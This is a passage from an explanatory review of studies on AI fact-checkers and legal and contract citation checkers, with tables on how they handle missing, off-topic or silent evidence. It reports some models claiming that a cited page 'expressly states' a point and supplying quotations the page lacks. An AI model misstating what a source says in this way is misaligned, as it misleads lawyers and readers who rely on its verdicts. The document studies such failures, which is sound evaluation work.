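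On FEVER, Llama 3.1 8B kept 56% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 32% after the fourth. GPT-4o-mini kept 45% and then 22%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept 25% after one deletion but under 2% after four.

The later rounds help separate memory from leftover evidence. FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to settle a claim, but not every sentence that could, so a verdict that survives one deletion may still be sound. Remembered answers should survive all four. Gemini kept almost none of its verdicts through the last round, which suggests that those it kept early on rested mostly on leftover evidence. Llama and GPT-4o-mini probably relied on memory for a good part of theirs. On SciFact, whose scientific claims models are less likely to have memorized, even Llama kept only 7% of its verdicts after four rounds.

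Memory still can't be the whole explanation. Deng and colleagues trained the same Llama model on FEVER claims whose evidence was always complete, then tested it on SciFact, which it hadn't trained on. It kept 85% of its accuracy after four deletions, even though the training can't have taught it much about SciFact's subject matter. More likely, it had learned always to decide because it had never seen an example where NEI was the right answer. Its accuracy before any deletion was 90%, so an ordinary benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem.

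The researchers also examined the models' internal states. As they deleted evidence, the untrained Llama's state moved towards the one it had when asked to judge the claim from general knowledge alone. They interpreted this as the model relying more on memory. This is suggestive at most, because deleting evidence makes the prompt more like one that never had any, whether or not the model then relies on memory.

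### When a remembered answer meets evidence

A model that uses memory to fill a gap in the evidence can also stick to that memory when the evidence contradicts it. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, using a test they call PAVE. They first asked each model about a claim several times with no evidence. They counted the model as confident if every answer was the same and as uncertain otherwise. Combining this with whether the answer was right gives four starting states.

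Where the model was right, they supplied evidence that GPT-4o had altered to point the other way and counted how often the model kept its answer. Where it was wrong, they supplied the true evidence and counted how often it changed its mind. Five of the seven models show the range:

| Model | Right and confident: kept | Right but uncertain: kept | Wrong and confident: corrected | Wrong and uncertain: corrected |
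|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 44% | 41% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 61% | 30% | 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 25% | 25% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 33% | 31% | 40% |

True evidence corrected confident mistakes less than half the time in every model. A model's accuracy without evidence also didn't predict how well it handled evidence. Qwen3-32B was right on 88% of claims with no evidence and DeepSeek-V3 on only 64%, but both scored about 45% after seeing altered evidence.

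In Sun and colleagues' second test, which used events from after the models' training, Llama 3 8B accepted the evidence in 95% of the cases where it had been confidently wrong, compared with 24% for Phi-4. But every claim in that test was true, so a model that tends to answer "supported" whenever it is given a news report would score highly.

PAVE can't provide a false verdict rate, because its evidence always favors one answer and its main test has only two labels. But its sorting step would be useful on the stripped packets. If the model reached those 43 verdicts from memory, most of them should be on claims where it gives the same answer every time without evidence, and the verdicts should match that answer.

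### Does stated confidence fall when the evidence is irrelevant?

Asking the model how sure it is might help catch unfounded verdicts. In the science-question experiments described earlier, Kim and colleagues recorded stated confidence as well as accuracy. They compared irrelevant passages with "gold" evidence, which supports the answer, and "coincidental" evidence, which mentions the right answer but gives a bad reason for it, such as a conversation that reminded someone of mitochondria.

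| Evidence | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 67% | 93% | 73% |
| Gold | 94% | 84% | 99% | 92% |
| Coincidental | 84% | 85% | 90% | 88% |
| Irrelevant | 71% | 53% | 86% | 70% |

Under the Bayesian rule, irrelevant evidence should not change a model's confidence, but it lowered confidence in both models. GPT-4o's confidence fell so little that, on average, it would still have passed a cut-off of, say, 80%. On grade-school arithmetic problems with irrelevant evidence, GPT-4o was 89% confident but answered only 20% correctly. Coincidental evidence is more worrying for a checker, because both models picked up the right answer from text that gave no good reason for it, and their confidence stayed within three points of its level with no evidence.

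The test follows the formula only loosely, because each figure is the model's average confidence in whatever answer it gave, not its belief in one fixed claim. That answer could change when the evidence changed. GPT-4o also answered only 200 questions per dataset. Still, high stated confidence can come from a good source or from a good memory, and a reader can't tell which from the number.

### Is a true but unsupported verdict a mistake?

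Researchers disagree about how to score a checker that gives the right answer when its source doesn't contain it. For someone who only wants to know whether the claim is true, this is a success. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) builds a task on this view. The checker sees only a claim, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", and turns the model's internal signals into a truth score. Doing without retrieval saves computation and removes a source of error. PAVE takes a similar view, giving a model a good score for keeping a true belief even when the supplied text contradicts it. Sun and colleagues also propose a method that returns the answer from memory when it is sufficiently more consistent across repeated runs than the answer from the evidence.

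For someone auditing a citation, the same verdict is over-assertion, which is a failure even if the claim is true. Deng and colleagues therefore treat NEI as the only correct verdict once the evidence is removed. Lu and Setiawan add the concern that a model can judge a claim using information that wasn't available to fact-checkers at the time. For example, Facebook was removing posts in April 2020 that said COVID-19 was made in a laboratory, but began allowing them in May 2021. A model trained later can draw on that change when it judges a claim from 2020.

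The scoring rule can change which checker looks best. Suppose that, on the stripped packets, a checker gains a point for each verdict that matches the correct label, loses a point for any other decided verdict and scores zero for an abstention. The all-9B Tribunal then comes first with 18 points, ahead of the 27B judge with 13 and the 9B judge with 11. If every decided verdict counts as an error instead, the 27B judge comes first, with 21 errors to the Tribunal's 38.

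The auditor has the stronger case when a checker presents its verdict as a reading of a source. Models are often wrong even when their answers are consistent. In PAVE, when DeepSeek-V3 gave the same answer every time, that answer was right only about 65% of the time, even though there were only two labels to choose from. If a verdict comes from the model's memory, a reader who sees "supported" next to a citation can't tell whether that memory is correct. A checker could serve both users by reporting what the source establishes and what the model would answer without it in separate fields, as long as it never uses the model's answer to fill in the source field.

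## Do checkers notice when a cited case does not support a legal claim?

A lawyer who cites a case in an American legal brief asserts that the case exists, that it stands for the proposition in the text, and that the cited page shows this. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) breaks down the example "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)". The names identify the parties, and "997 F.2d 762" gives the volume, the series of reports and the page where the decision starts. The number 767 is the pincite, the page that supports the lawyer's point.

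Checking that a case exists mostly means looking it up. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and a database search would have exposed most of them. To check the other two assertions, someone has to read the source. As in the invented *Orrin v. Tellway* example, a wrong case is an off-topic source, while a wrong page of the right case is usually on topic but does not address the claim.

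### Wrong cases and wrong pages

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether checkers notice unsupportive citations by corrupting real ones from court opinions and briefs. Some corruptions replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. Others, used only on opinions because the briefs lacked the necessary text, replaced it with a case the same opinion had cited a few paragraphs earlier. The hardest kept the case and changed only the page number.

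The checker saw the paragraph containing the citation, along with the text of the cited page, or the whole case if the citation gave no page. It then answered yes or no to whether the citation was "on point". A "no" therefore covers both "refuted" and NEI, and a wrong "yes" is false support. Verma ran fourteen model configurations, of which these six show the range:

| Model | Unrelated case caught | Nearby case caught | Wrong page caught | Valid citations flagged | Wrong page caught (briefs) | Valid citations flagged (briefs) |
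|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 99.6% | 90.2% | 48.5% | 15.6% | 64.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

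*Columns without "(briefs)" are for court opinions.*

The fourteen models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Newer models have since replaced all fourteen, but GPT-5.4 wasn't consistently better than GPT-5, so there is no clear trend to extrapolate.

The abstract gives 93–100% as the detection rate for wrong cases, which is a little generous because the models caught only 74% to 93% of nearby cases, which are also wrong. A case chosen at random can also turn out to be close to the original. In one random swap, *Bartlett v. Strickland*, on the Voting Rights Act, replaced *Wesberry v. Sanders*, on the courts' power to review how states draw congressional districts. The model accepted *Bartlett*, although the paragraph quoted words that appear only in *Wesberry*.

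### Reluctance or better reading?

GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in court opinions, but it also rejected over a third of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected very few valid ones and missed the most wrong pages. As with the stripped packets, comparing odds separates reluctance from skill. On court opinions, the ratio of a model's odds of flagging a wrong page to its odds of flagging a valid citation is 2.9 for GPT-4o and 13.4 for Opus. Turning on reasoning raised it from 5.1 to 9.9 for GPT-5.4. (The comparison is rough, because most citations in the opinions have no page number, and for those the checker read the whole case.)

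Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which required the model to confirm that any quoted words appear in the supplied text, to judge that text rather than the case in general, and not to write that a page "expressly states" something unless it does. With this prompt, the models caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages in opinions and 7 to 36 points more in briefs, but they also flagged 1 to 25 points more of the valid citations.

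Verma concludes that the prompt made the models "more skeptical overall, not more selective". That seems slightly too harsh, since the odds ratio on court opinions rose for twelve of the fourteen configurations, though most of the gains were small. For GPT-5.4 with reasoning, the ratio rose from 9.9 to 11.3. Opus had the best tradeoff, catching 51.5% of wrong pages, up from 36.5%, while its false alarms rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%.

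Suppose a document has 100 citations and five give the wrong page. If GPT-5.4 with reasoning did as well as it did on court opinions, it would catch about three of the five and wrongly flag about 12 of the other 95. With the stricter prompt, it would catch less than one more error on average and wrongly flag about six more citations.

### Why did the models accept the wrong page?

Verma read the explanations GPT-5 gave when it accepted a corrupted citation. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page misses, the explanation included a false claim that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something. One paragraph quoted a rule that courts must analyze statements "in context" but cited the wrong page of a case about Donald Trump's casino, a page that describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting quotation that the page doesn't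 contain.

Many of the paragraphs quote the cited case word for word. Among GPT-5's misses on these, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time, so an ordinary text search would have caught nearly all of them. (In the other 8% the words were present, and GPT-5 may well have been right.)

Verma attributes the errors to the models matching the topic without checking the proposition. The ordering of the results fits this explanation, but the models could also have made the same errors by relying on memory. When a citation gives the wrong page, the claim is true of the case, but the supplied page doesn't support it. GPT-5 wrote that one page of *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* "expressly states" that a worker must prove age was the but-for cause of an employer's action. The court does hold this, but three pages earlier. *Gross* is a well-known Supreme Court decision, so the model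 could have been recalling it.

Some of the "misses" may be correct answers, because a different page of the same case can also support the claim. Three legal analysts checked 23 citations from each dataset, a mixture of valid and corrupted ones, and agreed with the expected labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. In the worst case, 12% of the wrong-page pairs in opinions are valid and GPT-5.4 accepted all of them, but it would still have missed about a third of the rest. For briefs, the same assumption with 16% would explain nearly all of its misses. The brief labels are probably more accurate than 84%, because several models scored above 90% with the stricter prompt, but the result for opinions is clearly more reliable.

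The human check is also an imperfect match for the task, because the analysts had the full case and the models had only the page.

### Claims that the opinion never addresses

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, built a test called PARCEL based on the short explanations that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that …)". They had a language model write 849 supported claims from 85 recent decisions of the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, then alter them to make refuted and not-found versions. Of the 3,396 claims in total, about half are refuted, a quarter are supported and a quarter are not found.

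The model wrote every altered claim with the full opinion in view and under instructions to keep to its subject and the judge's vocabulary. The checker later received that same full opinion. The source is therefore never off-topic, and the not-found claims are on-topic but silent by construction. Demir and Canbaz made them in three ways:

- An invented precedent adds a relevant case that the opinion never mentions.
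- A missing detail adds a plausible fact that the opinion leaves out, such as the length of a sentence.
- An unaddressed argument says that the court declined to consider some common defence, when the opinion doesn't discuss that defence at all.

Seven models labeled claims "supported", "refuted" or "not found". In the pooled results, they labeled 15.4% of the claims whose correct label was "not found" as "supported", compared with 4.3% of those whose correct label was "refuted".

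| Model | Refuted claims called supported | Not-found claims called supported | Correct: invented precedent | Correct: missing detail | Correct: unaddressed argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 3.7% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.4% | 8.3% | 86% | 91% | 82% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.2% | 9.6% | 73% | 83% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 11.7% | 80% | 97% | 66% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.0% | 12.6% | 81% | 77% | 90% |
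| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 13.4% | 80% | 90% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 48.8% | 24% | 45% | 72% |

All seven models did worse on claims the source didn't address (not found) than on claims it contradicted (refuted), but Llama 3.3 accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the average rate of false support falls to 9.9% on not-found claims and stays at 4.3% on refuted ones. Llama's scores also make invented precedents look much harder than the other two kinds of claim. Across all seven models, scores average 74% for invented precedents, 83% for missing details and 82% for unaddressed arguments (Demir and Canbaz print averages one to two points lower). Without Llama, invented precedents and unaddressed arguments are nearly equal, at about 83% and 84%.

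Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage, because Demir and Canbaz used it to collect the sample explanations from real briefs and apparently also to write the test claims it then checked.

The labels are also debatable. Because the checker has the complete opinion, "refuted" is a reasonable answer when a claim says the court distinguished a precedent that the opinion never mentions. The models answered "refuted" on 5.4% of not-found claims. The official labels count those answers as errors, which brings the false verdict rate to 20.8%. GLM-4.7 seems to have called more not-found claims refuted (about 11%) than supported. For claims about unaddressed arguments, "supported" is arguably reasonable, since a court that never discusses a defence has, in a loose sense, declined to address it.

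Demir and Canbaz examined the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong and found that the errors often involved outside knowledge. One claim described an appeal in a case about "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion mentions only a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law. That section covers exactly this offence, but the opinion doesn't say so. Demir and Canbaz count "supported" as an error here. A lawyer would probably accept the claim after looking up the statute, so the disagreement is more about how much background knowledge a checker may use than about whether it misread the opinion.

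They suggest letting several models vote, because the models were rarely all wrong on the same claim. But by their counts, at least four of the seven models were wrong on 158 claims, so a majority vote could fail on up to 4.7% of the set, while Gemini 3 Flash alone failed on about 3%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 41% of Verma's wrong-page citations in court opinions and 12% of PARCEL's not-found claims. In both tests, the source comes from the right case but doesn't address the claim. A lawyer or judge wrote Verma's claims, which are true of the case, while in PARCEL a model made up the unsupported part. The tests also differ in the amount of text and the available answers, so we can't tell from these numbers which difference matters most.

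### When the checker has to find the case itself

Liu and colleagues gave their checkers a harder job, which was to find any faulty citations in a passage from a brief, using web searches and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Of the benchmark's 1,300 excerpts, 1,000 come from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, with errors added to half of those excerpts. The other 300 are statements by language models about what a case held, collected for an earlier study. The error types come from mistakes that courts have discussed in real filings. The scores below are from a test set of 390 excerpts.

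| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 caught | Gemini 2.5 Flash caught | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | Made-up volume, series and page | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Mismatched name | Name or reference taken from another real case | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong page | An earlier page of the same case | 53% | 19% | 4% |
| Misquotation | One or two words swapped for synonyms | 95% | 79% | 72% |
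| Misrepresented content | Holding altered, or misstated by a model | 83% | 60% | 66% |

GPT-5 caught the most errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were faulty, compared with 76% for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program.

Much of the reason for the wrong-page scores is that many of the models couldn't tell which page they were reading. Page numbers for many cases are available only in paid databases, and about a fifth of the opinions that the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The scores look similar to Verma's finding, but Verma's models had the cited page in the prompt and misjudged it.

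Misrepresented content is the error type closest to an unsupported claim. Its scores combine holdings that the case contradicts with holdings that it lacks, so they don't show how well checkers do when the case doesn't address the claim. A checker can also miss an error without ruling that the claim is supported. Liu and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's mistakes on three other error types and found that 37% of the misses happened because the model used up its 30 steps before finishing the check.

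The most relevant result concerns 132 genuine citations in the test excerpts that CourtListener couldn't find. When a search fails, a checker should look elsewhere or leave the citation undecided. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these citations as faulty, GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Code about 11%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 through other sources and left 33 undecided.

Figures from the same study show that a failed search is weak evidence of fabrication. CourtListener couldn't find about 10% of the 27,949 citations in the original briefs. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to draft legal documents, 6.6% of its citations were fabricated or had mismatched names. If CourtListener never finds a fabricated citation and misses 10% of real ones, then by Bayes' rule a missing citation in such a draft has at most about a 41% chance of being fabricated, so it is more likely to be real.

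### A prompt with no way to abstain

A checker can also rule on weak evidence because its prompt gives it no option to abstain. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) contains 6,294 plain-language claims about U.S. Supreme Court law, each labeled "supported", "refuted" or "overruled" (a later decision overturned the one the claim relies on). The baseline prompt allows only these three verdicts. The instructions are not to guess but, if unsure, to "provide your best estimate".

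That is defensible for scoring a benchmark where every claim has an answer. In practice, it would force the checker to give a definite verdict even when its search found nothing useful.

Putta and colleagues ran GPT-4o with this prompt on 500 claims. It chose the right verdict for 60.0% of them from memory and 57.4% with web search. Always answering "supported" would have scored 56%. They blame the drop on irrelevant cases the search returned, but the difference is only 13 claims, which could easily be chance. The model also had to name the cases behind each verdict. Their combined score implies that, even when GPT-4o's verdict from memory was right, it earned only about 31% of the available credit for naming the right cases.

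The researchers never ran the prompt with an "insufficient evidence" label added, so the study doesn't measure how much its absence hurt the results. They did get a hint while building the dataset, when they asked a model whether claims were consistent with a case, either with or without a summary of the case. The model always answered in the requested format when it had the summary, but many of its replies were malformed when it didn't, which Putta and colleagues attribute to hesitation. If they are right, a malformed reply was the model's only way to abstain, and a system that forces every reply into a valid label would hide these abstentions.

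### How close are these errors to real ones?

Verma's study is the only one of these that compares off-topic and silent sources using the same models and the same question. It supports a clear order for court opinions: the models accept almost no unrelated cases as support, 7% to 26% of nearby cases, and 39% to 63% of wrong pages. PARCEL adds that silence is harder to recognize than contradiction. The order in Verma's results is more reliable than the sizes of the gaps, because false support on silent sources ranges from under 4% to over 60% depending on the model and how the researchers paired claims with sources.

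Real filings contain both kinds of error, but not in these forms or proportions. In a 2025 Pennsylvania case that Liu and colleagues describe, an attorney cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving the exact words of a defamatory statement, but no page of the decision concerns that rule. A wrong-page test can show whether a checker reads the page, but not how often it would catch a citation like this one. The test also counts a fairly minor slip the same as a serious one. Of the 17 small human errors that GPT-5 found in the original briefs, two were ordinary wrong page numbers, where the case may still support the lawyer's point.

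PARCEL's claims are closer to the *Blackwell* error, since the opinion doesn't contain what they attribute to it. But a model wrote them so that the errors would be hard to spot, and they all concern real decisions from a single court. The most natural examples are the misstated holdings in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues. About 258 of its 416 misrepresentations are answers that language models gave when asked what a case held, though those models are now old and were not asked to write a brief.

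Liu and colleagues caution that results on partly synthetic errors may not carry over to real filings, which could be easier or harder to check. They put only one kind of error into each citation, whereas a fabricated citation in a real brief may have both a mismatched name and a false quotation, which gives a checker more chances to notice. But real briefs can also be much longer. The excerpts they tested contain at most 17 citations, while the longest brief they collected has over 1,000. Even on the excerpts, their best model ran out of steps nearly 30% of the time.

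## What do checkers say when a contract is silent?

Unlike a checker given the wrong page of a court decision, a checker given a contract usually has the whole document and must decide whether any of it bears on the claim. To test this, Koreeda and Manning (2021) collected 607 non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), in which a party promises to keep information secret, for *ContractNLI*. They wrote 17 statements, or hypotheses, about what an NDA might provide, such as that the receiving party may copy some of the information, and paired all 17 with every contract. Each pair is labeled "entailment", "contradiction" or "not mentioned", which correspond to "supported", "refuted" and NEI.

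ContractNLI's test set pairs each of 123 contracts with 17 hypotheses. Of the resulting 2,091 pairs, 968 are labeled entailment, 220 contradiction and 903 "not mentioned". All 17 hypotheses concern matters that NDAs commonly regulate, so the contract in a "not mentioned" pair is on topic but doesn't address the hypothesis. The dataset therefore can't show what a checker would do with an unrelated document.

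Even though the contract is complete, its silence doesn't make most of these hypotheses false. For example, an NDA with no term on reverse engineering neither forbids nor expressly allows it, so whether the parties may do it depends on the general law.

### Why silence is hard to establish

One or two sentences of a contract are usually enough to show that it entails or contradicts a claim, but to show that it is silent, a reader has to rule out every sentence and list item, about 78 on average. If a checker went through them one at a time and mistook 0.5% of them for evidence, it would return an unfounded verdict on about a third of silent contracts, assuming independent errors. The language models below read the whole contract in one prompt, so this isn't an estimate of their error rate.

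A general clause can also settle a point it doesn't mention. In one of Koreeda and Manning's examples, a contract lets the receiving party share information only with its "Representatives". That clause alone doesn't establish that outside advisers may see the information, but a definition elsewhere in the contract might count professional advisers as Representatives. Exceptions can also reverse a clause, sometimes from several pages away. In 28% of the pairs with a decided label, the evidence comes from separate parts of the contract.

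The people who labeled the contracts can miss a clause too. Two crowd workers marked possible evidence in most of the contracts, and one researcher decided the final labels, rereading most of the test contracts in full. If they all missed a clause, the label would be "not mentioned", and a checker that found the clause would lose a point for over-assertion. Checking a "not mentioned" label means reading the contract again, because unlike the other labels, it doesn't come with sentences that justify it.

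### Ten open-weight models, class by class

In *Breaking Bureaucracy*, Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026) ran ten recent open-weight models on the test contracts. They used compressed versions that fit on consumer hardware and gave the models no labeled examples. The prompt asked whether the contract "entails, contradicts, or is unrelated to the hypothesis". "Unrelated" is a poor description of silence, since an NDA with no term on copying is still related to a hypothesis about copying. The wording may have made the models more likely to answer "entails" or "contradicts", though the researchers didn't test this.

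Their scores follow Koreeda and Manning's method, which appears to score each of the 17 hypotheses separately and then average the results. A hypothesis with almost no true contradictions therefore counts as much as one with many. Suppose a model answers "contradiction" 40 times on one hypothesis and is right 30 times, then answers it twice on another and is wrong both times. Its precision is 75% on the first and 0% on the second, an average of 37.5%, although 30 of its 42 "contradiction" answers (71%) were right.

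| Model | Contradiction: precision | Contradiction: recall | Entailment: precision | Entailment: recall | Not mentioned: precision | Not mentioned: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 E2B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-4 26B | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Ministral-3 3B | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
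| Ministral-3 8B | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Qwen-3.6 35B | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

When a model answers "not mentioned", it is usually right, but it gives that answer too rarely. Precision on contradictions is very low, between 0.12 and 0.29.

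These averages are hard to interpret, however. For seven of the ten models, the published F1 score on contradictions is higher than the midpoint between precision and recall. That can't happen if all three are averages over the same hypotheses, because the F1 score for a single hypothesis never exceeds that midpoint. Possibly the scoring code treats hypotheses with no contradictions differently for each measure. The raw counts, which Baratov and colleagues also publish, avoid the problem:

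| Model | Silent, called "entailment" | Silent, called "contradiction" | Entailed, called "contradiction" | False verdict rate | Contradiction precision, all pairs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 E2B | 364 | 84 | 41 | 50% | 49% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 289 | 101 | 34 | 43% | 52% |
| Gemma-4 26B | 143 | 95 | 33 | 26% | 54% |
| Ministral-3 3B | 535 | 46 | 54 | 64% | 25% |
| Ministral-3 8B | 337 | 108 | 62 | 49% | 44% |
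| Ministral-3 14B | 293 | 163 | 56 | 50% | 44% |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 206 | 144 | 67 | 39% | 42% |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 184 | 113 | 57 | 33% | 48% |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 144 | 120 | 56 | 29% | 48% |
| Qwen-3.6 35B | 197 | 175 | 45 | 41% | 44% |

*Counts are averages over three runs. The last two columns are calculated from the counts.*

For most models, about half of the "contradiction" verdicts are right when all pairs are counted together. That is still poor, but much better than the averages suggest.

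For every model except Ministral-3 3B, most of the false contradictions come from silent contracts. For Qwen-3.6 35B, silent contracts account for 175 of 220. The test set has about as many entailed pairs as silent ones, so the difference isn't just due to how many pairs of each kind there are.

All ten models nevertheless labeled silent contracts "entailment" more often than "contradiction". On RefNLI, where most sentences are off-topic, false contradictions were more common than false entailments. This difference is consistent with the earlier suggestion that models mistake a passage for support only when it resembles the claim, since any NDA resembles a hypothesis about NDAs.

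The two most accurate models here, Gemma-4 26B and Qwen-3.5 27B, accepted contradicted hypotheses more often (23% and 20%) than hypotheses the contract didn't mention (16%). Exceptions that reverse a clause may partly explain this. In Demir and Canbaz's test on court opinions, silence was the hardest case for every model.

Baratov and colleagues also checked whether a model gives its label a lower probability when the label is wrong. On silent contracts, six of the ten models did so consistently across runs, but Gemma-4 26B did not.

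### One contract, twelve requests

Larger commercial models don't do much better on this test than the compressed Gemma-4 26B, which reached 81.2% accuracy in the other study. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 83.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 81.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The best model Koreeda and Manning trained in 2021 is tiny by comparison but reached 89.2%. It was trained on 423 labeled contracts, so it could learn where the annotators drew the line between "entailment" and "not mentioned", which a model without those examples has to guess.

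Zhang and colleagues also requested the same judgment twelve times for each chosen pair of contract and hypothesis, three times in each of four formats. The formats differed in whether the other 16 hypotheses were visible, whether the system had to label them too, and in what order.

One case pairs contract 85 with the hypothesis "Agreement shall not grant Receiving Party any right to Confidential Information". The official label is "not mentioned". Jev, a system that takes in a contract once and answers multiple-choice questions about it, returned "contradiction" on all twelve requests. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 returned "not mentioned" on all twelve. GPT-5.6 Terra did so on eleven, and its other request failed for technical reasons.

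Zhang and colleagues quote a clause that binds the receiving party "not to use the Information in any other way than set forth" in the agreement. They defend the official label by arguing that restricting use is different from granting a right. Their reading is reasonable, particularly because Koreeda and Manning titled this hypothesis "No licensing". But the title was only for human readers, and the hypothesis itself refers to "any right".

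A reader could defend either of the other labels. A contract that restricts a party to certain uses of information presumably permits those uses, and permission to use something is arguably a right to it, which would make "contradiction" correct. If the complete contract never grants a right, it is also true that the agreement grants none, which would make "entailment" correct. Most of the other hypotheses don't have this second problem, because they concern what the parties may or must do rather than what the agreement contains.

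The other three systems agree with the official label, which counts in its favor but doesn't prove it right. They may share a convention about how to read such clauses, and they may have seen ContractNLI's labels in training, since the dataset has been public since 2021. The published clause is also only one part of the contract, whereas "not mentioned" is a judgment about all of it. Jev's answer is best described as a disagreement with the dataset. In a larger sample, Jev gave the same wrong label twelve times, across four of the six contracts paired with this hypothesis, which suggests that it consistently reads the hypothesis differently and didn't just misread one contract.

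Voting can't change Jev's answer, whatever the correct label is, because any three or five of its twelve responses produce a majority for "contradiction". Zhang and colleagues found the same problem across a sample of 93 contracts, each with one hypothesis. Jev was right on 75.3% of requests. If its errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right about 85% of the time, but the actual figure was about 74%. Across four systems and two samples, three-way voting changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.1 points, and every interval included zero.

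Most of these repeated errors came from silent contracts. In the 93-contract sample, the four systems together had 42 cases where a system gave the same wrong label on all twelve requests. The official label was "not mentioned" in 28 of those cases, and the systems answered "entailment" in 18 of the 28 and "contradiction" in the other 10. Consistency was therefore a poor guide to accuracy. Jev gave the same answer all twelve times on 84 of the 93 contracts and was right on 80% of those, while Sonnet did so on 76 and was right on 92%.

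A vote among different systems would have produced "not mentioned" for contract 85, but voting wouldn't always help. On a hypothesis about limited use, each of the four systems got one contract in six wrong on all twelve requests. If all four got the same contract wrong, either they share a mistake or the label is wrong.

### How strict is "entailment"?

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, relabeled part of ContractNLI using definitions from formal logic. A premise P entails a hypothesis H if P and not-H can't both be true, and contradicts H if P and H can't both be true. Everything else is "neutral", including conclusions a lawyer would draw with the help of an unstated assumption.

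| Original label | Pairs | Became neutral | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 210 | 71 | 34% |
| Contradiction | 66 | 18 | 27% |

*The "pairs" column is worked back from the published changes and new totals. The totals sum to 500, although the text of the paper gives 400 relabeled examples.*

In one example, a clause limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed", and the hypothesis is that the receiving party may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. Wang and colleagues label this neutral because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure. In another, a contract covers information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". They say this doesn't entail that confidential information may include spoken information. That seems too strict, since anyone who understands the words knows that speech is a way of disclosing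 something. Even a formal definition doesn't settle which facts about language count as assumptions.

People trained in formal reasoning also had trouble telling "entailment" from "neutral". Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels (a kappa of 0.63), and most of their disagreements were between these two labels.

Some labels may instead have changed because the annotators didn't have the rest of the contract. The premises in the published examples are single clauses, and Wang and colleagues leave reasoning over whole documents to future work. The purpose of a disclosure, for instance, might appear in the contract's opening paragraph. The study therefore probably overstates how many entailments would become neutral if the annotators had the full contract.

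Some labels also changed in the opposite direction, with 18 of about 224 pairs (8%) moving from "not mentioned" to entailment or contradiction, even though the new standard is stricter. The first annotators may have missed something in some of these pairs, in which case a checker that gave a decided verdict was right.

The false verdict rate depends heavily on the choice of definition. Gemma-4 26B's rate is 26% on the original labels. If a third of the entailments in the test set were relabeled neutral, and the model had ruled on those as often as on the rest, the same answers would give a rate of about 45%.

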